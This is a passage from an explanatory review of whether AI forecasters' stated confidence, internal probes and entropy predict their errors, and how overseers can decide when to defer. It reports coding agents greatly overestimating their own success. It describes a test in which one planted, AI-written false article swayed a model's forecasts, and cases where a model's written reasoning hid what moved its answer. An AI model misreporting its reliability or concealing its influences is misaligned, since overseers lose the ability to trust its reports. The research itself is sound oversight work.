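m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1).

The numerator, m(1 − m), is the irreducible uncertainty of an event with probability m. Suppose the calibrator used α + β = 40 for every question, and so could not tell well-founded forecasts from poorly founded ones. Its variance and the expected Brier score would both still be about five times higher for a 50% forecast than for a 5% forecast. A fair test would compare the calibrator's variance with m(1 − m) alone, but Dai and colleagues compared it only with stated confidence and sampling.

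The variance may also measure how difficult a question is, because the calibrator learned from human forecasts how much people disagree about a question or how much its price moves. A high variance may therefore identify questions that the human crowd also forecasts badly, and the crowd's forecast is often what an overseer would use instead of the AI's.

### Recalibration and the Kalshi test

Recalibration adjusts a system's stated probabilities according to its past record. Platt scaling, a standard method, replaces a forecast q with σ(Aq + B), where σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and A and B are fitted to resolved questions. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases as q rises. Both methods treat all forecasts of 40% alike, whatever the question. They can improve calibration, but they can't change the ranking of events by probability except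 by creating ties. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator takes the question as an input, so it can also change the ranking.

Dai and colleagues then tested all three methods on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a platform that none of the methods had learned from. The table shows results for forecasts by Qwen3-32B, an open model.

| Correction | Brier score, original test | ECE, original test | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
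|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

The standard methods improved calibration on the original platforms but made it worse on Kalshi. A likely cause is the mix of outcomes in the original test set, where 83% of questions resolved "no". If a model's 40% forecasts come true only 15% of the time on such questions, recalibration learns to turn 40% into 15%, even on a platform where 40% was about right. The new calibrator held up better, perhaps because it can take account of the question. The Kalshi test did not measure whether the calibrator's variance still tracked error.

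Much of the improvement on the original test set required no forecasting skill. A forecaster who gave every question a 17% chance would have scored 0.141, better than Qwen3-32B's uncorrected forecasts and close to the Platt-scaled ones. The best result was on Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts, which the calibrator improved from 0.146 to 0.125, a skill score of 0.11 relative to a constant 17% forecast. The human crowd scored 0.061.

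### Why the two studies disagree

The World Cup researchers ranked confidence within each model, which avoids mixing models that use the scale differently. This method probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Dai and colleagues also appear to have plotted each model separately.

The range of topics is a more plausible cause. Questions about football matches are all of the same kind, so a model can compare one match with another. When the questions range across elections, company results and film awards, a confidence of 0.8 may partly reflect how familiar the topic sounds. Neither study tested this, but Dai and colleagues could by ranking confidence within each topic.

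The prompts also differed. Dai and colleagues asked how confident the model was in the probability it had just given, whereas the football prompt was about confidence in the overall forecast, which included a most likely scoreline. A model could reasonably answer the football question by reporting how strong the favourite was. If so, its confidence would track error on lopsided matches even if it could not judge the quality of its own probabilities.

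Results on questions with known answers also depend heavily on the test conditions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, but these figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. Rewording the confidence question without changing its meaning shifted stated confidence in the same answers by 4 to 8 points on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.28 to 0.36 for four families of open models, which were more confident in invented answers than in correct ones.

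The football models were also about a year newer, and newer models' stated confidence may be a better guide to their accuracy. Chance could have contributed too, because the thousands of football forecasts cover only 104 matches and the models mostly agreed about them. If the highest and lowest confidence groups each amounted to about 35 separate matches, the 23-point difference in accuracy would be about two standard errors.

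Both studies measured raw error, so neither shows whether confidence identifies questions on which the AI adds information beyond other available forecasts. The football study included bookmakers' odds for every match but did not compare them with the models' forecasts within each confidence group. The odds may have been a source of the models' confidence, since the models' written explanations mentioned markets or odds 60 percentage points more often when search was available.

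Tiwari and colleagues tested whether stated confidence predicted when one of their four models would beat the existing forecast. The AUROC was between 0.463 and 0.501, no better than chance. A score based on how the model had compared with existing forecasts on earlier questions had an AUROC of 0.681. These models were fairly weak and had no search tools, so the result may not hold for the best systems of late 2026. It still suggests that an overseer who wants to improve on a market price should look at the AI's record against market prices before asking the AI how sure it is.

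### Forecasts of a model's own success

An AI system can also forecast whether it will complete a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. These forecasts resolve within minutes or hours, and researchers can repeat the task, so they can gather evidence much faster than with forecasts of world events.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to agents built on three models. Other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code. These estimators could look at files but not run anything.

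| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models greatly overestimated their chances, and their estimates barely separated successes from failures. Every model's estimates were slightly better before it saw the finished code than after, though the differences are well within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassured the models reviewing it. On one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it doubted the exact setting could be found, then 82% after reading code that turned out to be wrong.

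Doubts that arose during the work were no more informative. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% when three quarters was done, but it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed.

Telling the reviewers to look for faults lowered their estimates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered them almost equally on successes and failures, and cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates cut the ECE to 0.01, but it left the ranking of tasks as poor as before, and a constant forecast of 35% would have had an ECE of zero. For the other two models, looking for faults lowered the estimates more on failures than on successes. This may be a real improvement in discrimination, but the samples are too small to be sure.

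*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked confidence over much longer tasks. Agents built on five open models searched the web for answers to hard questions, taking up to 80 steps, and reported their confidence at each step. When they finished, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal tested, including confidence, exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining several signals did not improve the early predictions.

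The agents often changed direction, which helps explain why their early confidence predicted success so poorly. On one set of questions, 87% of attempts included at least one explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 changes per attempt. If an agent is 70% confident in a line of search it later abandons, that confidence is little evidence about its final answer. Confidence had almost no correlation with success before the last change of direction, and the correlation rose steadily after it.

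Even the final confidence was too high, averaging 65% when only about 31% of attempts succeeded. It was still useful for choosing which answers to reject. Rejecting answers with a final confidence below 80% caught 46% of all wrong answers, and 95% of the rejected answers were wrong. Restarting the agent after a low final confidence also worked better than interrupting it whenever its confidence dropped, for a similar number of steps.

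Li and colleagues' final AUROC of 0.85 is probably higher than Kaddour and colleagues' 0.51 to 0.58 for finished code because the tasks gave the agents different evidence. An agent that has found a person who fits every clue in a question has good reason to be confident, while a reviewer who can't run a program has to guess whether it works. On a different set of programming tasks, where agents could run commands and see the results, Li and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 at the end and 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through.

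Most forecasts of world events resemble the earlier stages of these tasks, because the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet. High confidence at the end of a search shows at most that the AI has found what is currently available. Agents can also be slow to revise a forecast as evidence arrives. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a test of eight models controlling agents that navigate and handle objects, the predicted final outcome changed from one report to the next only 12.5% of the time. When the prediction stayed the same, the models' confidence in it rose on average after they reported progress, though it rose less when they had made none.

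### Training for calibrated confidence

Rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it no reason to report its confidence honestly. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. Penalising the model by (q − y)² encourages honesty, but on its own this penalty has a loophole. A model could avoid it entirely by giving an answer it knows is wrong, with a confidence of 0. The reward y − (q − y)² closes the loophole. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

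p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

This is highest when the model gives its best answer and states its true chance of being right.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler kind of self-assessment in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. Before answering, a model chose whether to solve a problem itself or pass it to a stronger system. The researchers first had the model attempt each problem five times to see whether it could solve it. They then trained the model to choose using reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when its choice matched this result and −1 when it didn't.

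Prompting alone had worked poorly. Two untrained models chose to attempt all 722 programming problems, although they solved only 56% and 68%. On mathematics, reinforcement learning made six models better at choosing whether to attempt a problem. Their macro F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and give both choices equal weight, rose from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89. Reinforcement learning preserved the models' ability to solve problems, whereas training them to imitate the correct choices left them with about a third of their original mathematics performance on average.

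A model could make good choices just by recognising problems that are hard for everyone. Yang and colleagues tested this on the programming problems, using another small model's success rate as a measure of general difficulty. After they controlled for that rate, the trained models' choices still correlated with their own success rates at 0.22 to 0.32. When they controlled for the trained models' own success rates instead, the choices' correlation with the other model's success rate was at most 0.09. This is evidence that the choices reflected more than general difficulty, although one small model's success rate is an imperfect measure of it.

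The trained model's choices about which problems to decline also improved results when another system could answer those problems. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% of problems correctly, and a much larger model answered 86%. Sending the larger model the problems that the trained model declined raised accuracy to 80%, compared with 72% when the same number of problems was chosen at random.

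When a model forecasts an event, its answer is a probability, so developers can reward it directly with a scoring rule. Dai and colleagues compared two models trained this way with the models they started from. OpenForecaster-8B, whose rewards included the Brier score, had a lower ECE than its starting model on both the original test (0.084 against 0.164) and Kalshi (0.093 against 0.116). Future-as-a-label-32B, trained with a logarithmic score, had a lower ECE than its starting model on the original test (0.046 against 0.111) but a higher one on Kalshi (0.159 against 0.097). Training for calibration can therefore fail on a new platform in the same way as recalibration. Adding the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator to the starting models gave better Brier scores than either trained model on both sets of questions.

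These rewards improve the probability but don't train a model to judge how reliable that probability is. Developers could train the model to give a separate confidence score that predicts the forecast's squared error. The expected error includes the irreducible uncertainty, p(1 − p), so a model could do well by learning which events are hard to predict. Training the score to predict how much the forecast's error exceeds that of a base rate or market price would remove that term, so the model would have to learn where its forecasts are more accurate than the alternative. Each label would still be very noisy because an event happens only once, whereas Yang and colleagues could have a model attempt the same problem many times.

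## Probing the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's forecast will prove correct. It uses the model's activations rather than the text the model writes, which includes its stated confidence. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a prompt and writes a reply. Researchers train the probe on questions whose outcomes are known, without changing the model's weights.

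### How a probe works

Each layer of the model computes a list of D numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), so a text of N tokens produces a table with N rows and D columns. Texts vary in length, but a probe, which is a simple classifier, needs an input of fixed size, so researchers first pool the table into a fixed number of values. Mean pooling averages each column over all the tokens. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that the probe learns. Covariance pooling combines the columns into a smaller set of features, then averages the product of each pair over the tokens.

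Averaging the product of two features can preserve information that averaging each feature separately loses. Suppose one feature is active where the text mentions an official announcement and another where it expresses doubt. In a text of two tokens, both features might be 1 on the same token and 0 on the other, or each might be 1 on a different token. Each feature averages 0.5 in both cases, but their product averages 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

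If φ(X) is the pooled result, the probe's estimate that the forecast is correct is

p = σ(W · φ(X) + b),

where σ is the S-shaped function used in Platt scaling. Training adjusts W and b, along with any weights used in pooling, to minimise the average of

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. Among forecasts that look alike to the probe, this penalty is lowest when p equals the share that are correct. Training therefore pushes the probe towards calibration as well as discrimination.

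### The Goodfire and Eternis study

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) applied this method to forecasts of world events. The study comes from Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining models' internals, and Eternis, which trains forecasting models, so both have an interest in the result. Goodfire's AI research system ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed its work.

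Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is the open model Qwen3-8B with further training in forecasting. The questions came from OpenForesight, a dataset built from news articles and introduced in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). Answers are short names, places or dates, never quantities. One question asks where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have their first court hearing (the answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court). Most prompts also contain five news articles. The model gives one answer and the probability that it is right, so on these questions the stated confidence and the forecast are the same number.

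The researchers tried probes at all 36 layers and at several points in the model's reasoning, and chose a covariance probe at layer 21. They tested it on ten answers to each of 302 questions. They also trained probes on two general-purpose open models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, using about 12,000 answers to 3,945 questions for each.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
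|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the Eternis model, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the model's stated confidence did, but the probe's probabilities were more accurate. Answers with a stated confidence of about 93% were right only 70% of the time, and those with a stated confidence of 75% were right only 44% of the time.

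The calibration comparison favored the probe, because it had been trained on thousands of graded answers while the stated confidence was left uncorrected. Applying Platt scaling or isotonic regression to the stated confidence, using the same graded answers, might have closed much of the gap. Sarfati and colleagues compared the probe with corrected confidence only in mathematics. On competition problems, for a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe was still better at separating correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

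The GLM results are more promising for an overseer, since correcting the stated confidence would not improve its ranking of answers. But some of the probes' advantage could come from leakage. The researchers cut off each text before the final answer, but a model often drafts its answer earlier in its reasoning, where the probe can detect it. Only 423 of GLM-4.7-Flash's 2,960 test answers had a usable stated confidence and no such draft. On these, the probe's lead in AUROC shrank to 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.111. For GLM-4.5-Air, the researchers removed answers whose reasoning already contained a stated probability, and the lead was still 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149).

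Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels performed at chance, as expected. These controls do not rule out that some outcomes were in the GLM models' training data. The test questions include events from the summer of 2025, and a probe could score well by detecting that a model had memorized the answer.

The Eternis probe was less well calibrated on news sources outside its training set. Its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports and to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. Stated confidence had a higher ECE on both (0.089 and 0.178), and its AUROC on Al Jazeera was only 0.587. The study reports no AUROC for the probe on these sources, so it is unclear whether the probe's scores still separated right answers from wrong ones there.

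### Whether a probe detects more than difficulty

Probes on the Eternis model reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. All ten answers to a question share the same prompt, so a probe at that point can only distinguish between questions, not between answers to the same question. The chosen probe, applied near the end of the reasoning, did no better.

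*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high AUROC can be misleading here. An AI agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, and solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.5 within each task, because it gives every attempt at a task the same score.

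AUROC over all attempts is a weighted average,

AUROC = w · AUROC(same question) + (1 − w) · AUROC(different questions),

where w is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from a single question. With 302 questions, ten answers to each and an accuracy of about 37%, w can be at most about 0.3% in the Eternis test. The reported AUROC therefore measures almost entirely how well the probe ranks questions.

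Later work on other tasks suggests that probes have little predictive power once question difficulty is held constant. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed a published probe that predicted success in mathematics from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 over all attempts but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues likewise found that probes early in a programming task only weakly separated successful from failed attempts at the same task.

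An overseer can still use a measure of difficulty to decide which questions to rely on an AI for. The practical issue is whether a probe measures difficulty better than features that are easier to obtain. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), adding internal states to a baseline of token probabilities and question features raised AUROC by only about 0.05, a gain too uncertain to count as established. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which used physics questions, a probe was statistically indistinguishable from a fitted measure of entropy. Sarfati and colleagues compared their forecasting probes with stated confidence but not with a classifier that sees only the question's text. They also didn't score a simple alternative to the model, such as choosing the name that appears most often in the articles, so the probe's results don't show where the model does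 better than such a method.

### The spread of answers before reasoning

The same study also tested a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, without reasoning by starting its reply with an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer immediately. On 67% of the test questions, this answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning. The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90).

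The forced reply also provides a measure of spread. The researchers took the eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and applied the formula for semantic entropy, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are three candidates for the host of a summit. The model gives Geneva a probability of 0.48, Vienna 0.09 and Doha 0.03, and the remaining probability is on answers outside the list. Dividing by the total of 0.60 gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so

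H = 0.80 × 0.223 + 0.15 × 1.897 + 0.05 × 2.996 ≈ 0.61.

If the rescaled probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, H would be 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three candidates. With eight candidates the maximum is 2.08. Unlike semantic entropy, this measure needs only one short pass through the model.

Sarfati and colleagues divided the 302 test questions into thirds by entropy:

| Entropy before reasoning | Accuracy of forced answer | Accuracy after reasoning |
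|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 54% | 56% |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% |
| Highest third | 9% | 13% |

One proposal is that the system should answer at once when entropy is low, reason when it is moderate, and fetch more evidence when it is high. The experiments tested only the choice between answering and reasoning. A small classifier used entropy and three similar measures to determine when to skip the reasoning. This reduced the generated text by 30% to 47%, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of what the system achieved when it always reasoned.

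There is less evidence for treating the middle and highest thirds differently. Reasoning added four points in both, and even that gain is uncertain because each third had only about 100 questions. The researchers also did not test whether fetching evidence would improve forecasts on the high-entropy questions. Some of these questions may have many plausible answers, in which case more articles might not help.

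The ranking is useful but not sufficient for deciding which answers to trust. An overseer who accepted only the lowest third would still find 44% of those answers wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model's stated confidence was at least competitive with the ranking. In the temperature test below, about 22% of its answers had a stated confidence above 90%, and roughly 72% of those were right, though this result comes from a different model and covers a smaller share of answers.

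Calculating entropy requires less access than probing, because it uses the probabilities of possible replies rather than the model's activations. Sampling many forced answers gave almost the same distribution as calculating it directly (correlation 0.98), so an overseer who can switch off a model's reasoning might be able to estimate the entropy by asking the same question repeatedly.

### Agreement at different temperatures

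Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Sarfati and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter model at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and collected ten answers to each of 296 questions at each temperature. The share of answers that matched the most common one fell steadily from 66% to 30%. Accuracy stayed at about 37% up to a temperature of 1.6, then fell to 33% at 2.0, where some replies were malformed. Average stated confidence stayed near 50%.

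The same level of agreement therefore means different things at different temperatures. If an overseer accepts forecasts on which at least six of ten answers agree, raising the temperature will reduce the number accepted, even though the average answer is no worse. The threshold has to be set at the temperature the system will use. The test compared averages across temperatures and didn't compare questions at the same temperature, so agreement may still be informative when the temperature is fixed.

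### When the evidence contains the answer

The strongest predictor in the study was whether the news articles in the prompt mentioned the true answer. Depending on the set of questions, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did and 26% to 33% when they didn't. The model seems good at choosing the right candidate from the text but much worse at supplying one itself. Part of the gap may also arise because articles are more likely to mention the outcome of an already predictable event, such as a match whose venue has been announced.

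An overseer can't use this feature directly, because checking whether the articles contain the true answer requires knowing that answer. The feature also doesn't explain most of entropy's predictive value. The articles contained the true answer for 16% of the low-entropy questions and 5% of the high-entropy ones. If having the answer in the articles raises accuracy by about 60 points, this 11-point difference accounts for only about 7 points of the 43-point accuracy gap between the two groups.

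A judgement of whether the articles contain enough information to answer the question could serve as a stand-in. In *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro made this judgement for 115 factual questions without seeing the true answers, and it agreed with human labels 93% of the time. Combining such ratings with a model's confidence raised the share of correct answers among those the model gave by up to 2 to 10%, depending on the model. Even when the context was insufficient, leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly.

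Evidence published beforehand is rarely enough to answer a forecasting question, so the judge would have to rate how much it narrows the possible answers. An overseer could also check whether the articles mention the model's answer. For a model that has no articles, *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) proposes using another proxy, the model's recall of facts, to diagnose its forecasting errors.

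None of these checks would catch a plausible but false article. Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading, AI-written article to each of 489 prompts. The model's forecast followed the false evidence on about 84% of the questions. The model nearly always cited the article, so a reader could at least see what it had relied on.

The model's written reasoning was less informative about how genuine articles affected its forecasts. When the researchers removed these articles one at a time, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary runs. An overseer who wants to know whether a forecast depends on a single source should therefore remove that source and ask again, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

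The researchers call their probe a "lie detector" because its estimate tended to shift with the stated probability, even where the reasoning didn't change. Across both experiments, the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. But an overseer who reruns the forecast already sees the stated probability move, so the probe's shift adds little when deciding whether to trust the forecast.

### Obstacles to using probes on forecasts

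The forecasting probes come from fairly small open models, so it is unclear how well the results apply to the best systems of late 2026. Larger models may have stronger internal signals. In *No Answer Needed*, a study of probes that see only the question, the signal was strongest in the largest model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, but the probes did poorly on arithmetic. Long reasoning may make the signal harder to extract. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that for an open model set to high reasoning effort, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a more flexible probe had 0.76.

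A probe can also fail on new kinds of question. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one set of factual questions had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three others. Probes refitted to each set worked well, so the models' activations contained information about correctness, but in a different pattern for each set. Training on several sets together improved transfer considerably. An overseer with a probe trained on political forecasts would therefore need to test it on resolved economic forecasts to find out whether it works on economic questions.

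The open-ended format also matters because an answer such as the name of a court is either right or wrong, whereas a yes/no forecast is a probability. A probe trained to predict whether yes/no forecasts fall on the right side of 50% would mostly learn how close the event's probability is to 50%. Training it on excess error would avoid this, but the labels would be as noisy as they are for a learned confidence score.

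Lack of access is a more immediate obstacle. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that many deployed agents don't expose their internal states to users. If the developer supplies a probe's estimates instead, the overseer has to trust them or check them against outcomes.

Even a developer has to wait for those outcomes. A probe fits one model's activations, so a new model generally needs a new probe, and the safest training questions resolve after the new model's training data ends. The GLM probes each used almost 4,000 questions. A developer could collect that many short-range questions within weeks, but for forecasts a year ahead, the model might be replaced before the outcomes were known.

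## Combining features in one rule and testing it on later questions

An overseer usually sees several features of a forecast at once, and they can conflict. For example, the AI's repeated answers might agree closely on a question that has no base rate and will not resolve for two years. The overseer still has to accept the AI's forecast, use another source's, or ask for more work, such as a further search. With a written rule, the overseer makes this choice the same way every time and so can test the rule.

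### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced a way of training such rules that they call learning to defer. Rules like Chow's usually charge a fixed penalty for each refusal. Madras and colleagues replaced the penalty with the loss of whoever decides instead. If s is 1 when the system defers and 0 when it answers, the rule should minimise the total over all cases of

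(1 − s) × (the model's loss) + s × (the fallback's loss).

Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and often misses melanomas without pigment. A rule with a fixed penalty would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model's uncertain answer may be better. The two approaches are equivalent only when the fallback has the same loss on every case, which a base rate or market price rarely does.

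*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers a choice among several sources, each with a known fee. The best rule picks the source with the lowest expected loss plus fee. The AI after more research can count as one of these sources. Suppose the AI's expected loss on a question is 0.22, the baseline's is 0.21, and further research would lower the AI's to 0.19. If the fee for that research is equivalent to 0.01, the total is 0.20, the lowest of the three. If the fee is equivalent to 0.03, the total is 0.22, so the overseer should use the baseline.

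The expected losses are unknown, so the overseer has to estimate them from resolved cases. Standard training methods need a loss that changes smoothly, but a choice between two sources switches abruptly, so researchers train on a smooth substitute. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gives one for classification and proves that, with enough data, minimising it leads to the best choices. Madras and colleagues train the model as well as the rule, so that the model suits the fallback, but an overseer who buys forecasts from a company can train only the rule.

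### Three groups of questions and two rules

Suppose an overseer has 300 resolved questions, 100 in each of three groups, with these average Brier scores:

| Group | AI | Baseline | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare events | 0.03 | 0.02 | +0.01 |
| Questions with a base rate | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Long-range one-off events | 0.22 | 0.21 | +0.01 |

A rule that accepts the AI's forecasts where its error is below 0.10 keeps only the rare events. A rule that accepts them where the excess error is negative keeps only the questions with a base rate. If the baseline supplies the forecast wherever the rule declines the AI's, the results are:

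| Rule | AI's error on accepted questions | Average error on all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the AI | – | 0.130 |
| Always use the AI | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Use the AI where its raw error is low | 0.03 | 0.133 |
| Use the AI where its excess error is negative | 0.12 | 0.117 |

The raw-error rule has by far the lowest selective risk but the worst overall result, worse than if the overseer never used the AI.

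Sorting questions into groups stops working as features accumulate. Five yes/no features make 32 groups, which leaves about nine of the 300 questions in each. A regression gets around this by estimating one effect per feature from all the questions together. An invented example is

predicted excess error = −0.05 + 0.03 × (1 if there is no base rate) + 0.005 × (months to resolution) + 0.1 × (standard deviation of repeated answers).

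For a question with a base rate that resolves in two months and has a standard deviation of 0.05, the prediction is −0.035, so the overseer accepts the AI's forecast. For a one-off event a year away with a standard deviation of 0.10, the prediction is +0.05, so the overseer defers. The formula adds the effects of the features, so its predictions would be wrong if, for example, a long horizon made the AI's forecasts worse only when there was no base rate.

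### Testing whether features predict the better forecast

Economists have a formal test for this kind of rule. Let d be one forecasting method's excess error over another's on a single question. Older tests check whether d averages zero, meaning that the two methods are equally accurate on average. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) introduces a test of whether anything known when the forecasts are made predicts which method will do better. The test's hypothesis is that the expected value of d is zero given all that information. If that is true, d multiplied by any feature known at the time must also average zero, and the test checks this for the features the researcher has chosen.

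When the features only say which group a question belongs to, the test statistic is the sum over groups of

n × m² / (m² + v),

where n is the number of questions in the group, m is the average of d and v is its variance. Suppose d has a standard deviation of 0.05 for the rare events and 0.15 for the other two groups. The three terms are then 3.8, 6.6 and 0.4, for a total of 10.9. If the hypothesis were true, a total above 7.8 would occur only about 5% of the time, so the test rejects it. A test of the plain average would find nothing, because d averages −0.007 over all 300 questions with a standard error of 0.007.

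After a rejection, Giacomini and White suggest regressing past values of d on the features and using the result to choose the next forecast, as in the invented formula above. The user can set a threshold other than zero, for instance to require a clear advantage before switching away from the baseline. They also warn that the test can miss a real difference if the researcher leaves out a feature that matters, and that adding many weak features dilutes the effect of the strong ones.

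*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* criticizes Giacomini and White's test, whose hypothesis is that two forecasts have equal expected accuracy given what is known. It argues that this hypothesis can't be true under the scheme they assume, in which each forecasting method is refitted on a moving window of recent data, and that for many common kinds of data it is false even without refitting. If two forecasts almost never have exactly equal expected accuracy, we learn little by rejecting equality. The size of the rule's gain on questions not used to fit it is more informative.

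### A supervisor that searches again

The *AIA Forecaster* uses a rule with all three options. Ten agents research a question separately, and a supervising agent reads their reasoning and looks for disagreements. It then runs new searches to settle them, such as looking up a disputed base rate, and proposes a new forecast with a confidence of high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast only if the confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average of the ten. The team compared this with simpler methods on 498 ForecastBench questions:

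| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Supervisor picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor writes a new forecast without searching | 0.1168 |
| Plain average of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches, with the confidence rule | 0.1125 |

Without new searches, the supervisor did worse than a plain average, apparently because it gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. Disagreement therefore seems more useful as a reason to look for evidence than as something for another model to resolve. But the gain over the average is only 0.0015 and may be due to chance. The comparison also changes both the searching and the confidence rule, so it doesn't show whether the supervisor's confidence was useful.

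### Mixing instead of choosing

An overseer can also combine two forecasts. If f is the AI's forecast, g is the market price and w is the weight on the AI, the mixture's Brier score is

w × (AI's score) + (1 − w) × (market's score) − w(1 − w) × (average of (f − g)²).

The last term is the benefit of mixing, and it grows with the disagreement between the two. The *AIA Forecaster* team found the best weight for two sets of questions:

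| Questions | AI | Market | Mixture | Best weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |
| 1,610 forecasts on heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |

The mixture beat both of its parts on the heavily traded markets but did slightly worse than the AI alone on the ForecastBench questions. The AI's score on those questions matches that of the version that had been given the price, which may be why adding the price again did not help.

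The two weights are so different that neither is safe to reuse. According to the formula, applying the first set's weight of 0.87 to the second set would have given an overseer a score of about 0.119, worse than the market alone. The team scored each mixture on one forecast at a time, after fitting the weight to all the others. For the heavily traded markets, the others included forecasts of the same event on four other dates, as well as forecasts of later events. Because the team fitted only one weight, this makes the score look hardly any better than it should, but it doesn't test whether a weight fitted to past questions will work on later ones.

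Other results on mixing are divided. *Forecasting Future Language* reports that mixing improved predictions in its earnings-call markets. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four models on 144 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi that opened in September 2026. All four were less accurate than the market, and a mix with 80% of the weight on the market price scored slightly worse than the price alone (0.179 against 0.176).

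### A rule with several features in use

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a Polymarket trading system that rejects a forecast if its market data is outdated, the model's confidence is low, too little money is available to trade against, or the system already has too much at stake on the same event. They replayed 58 of the system's past trades under different rules, with the forecasts held fixed. With all 58 trades included, the Brier score on those that had resolved was 0.329. Keeping only forecasts more than five percentage points from the market price left 48 trades and a score of 0.302. Applying the full set of checks left 42 trades and a score of 0.258.

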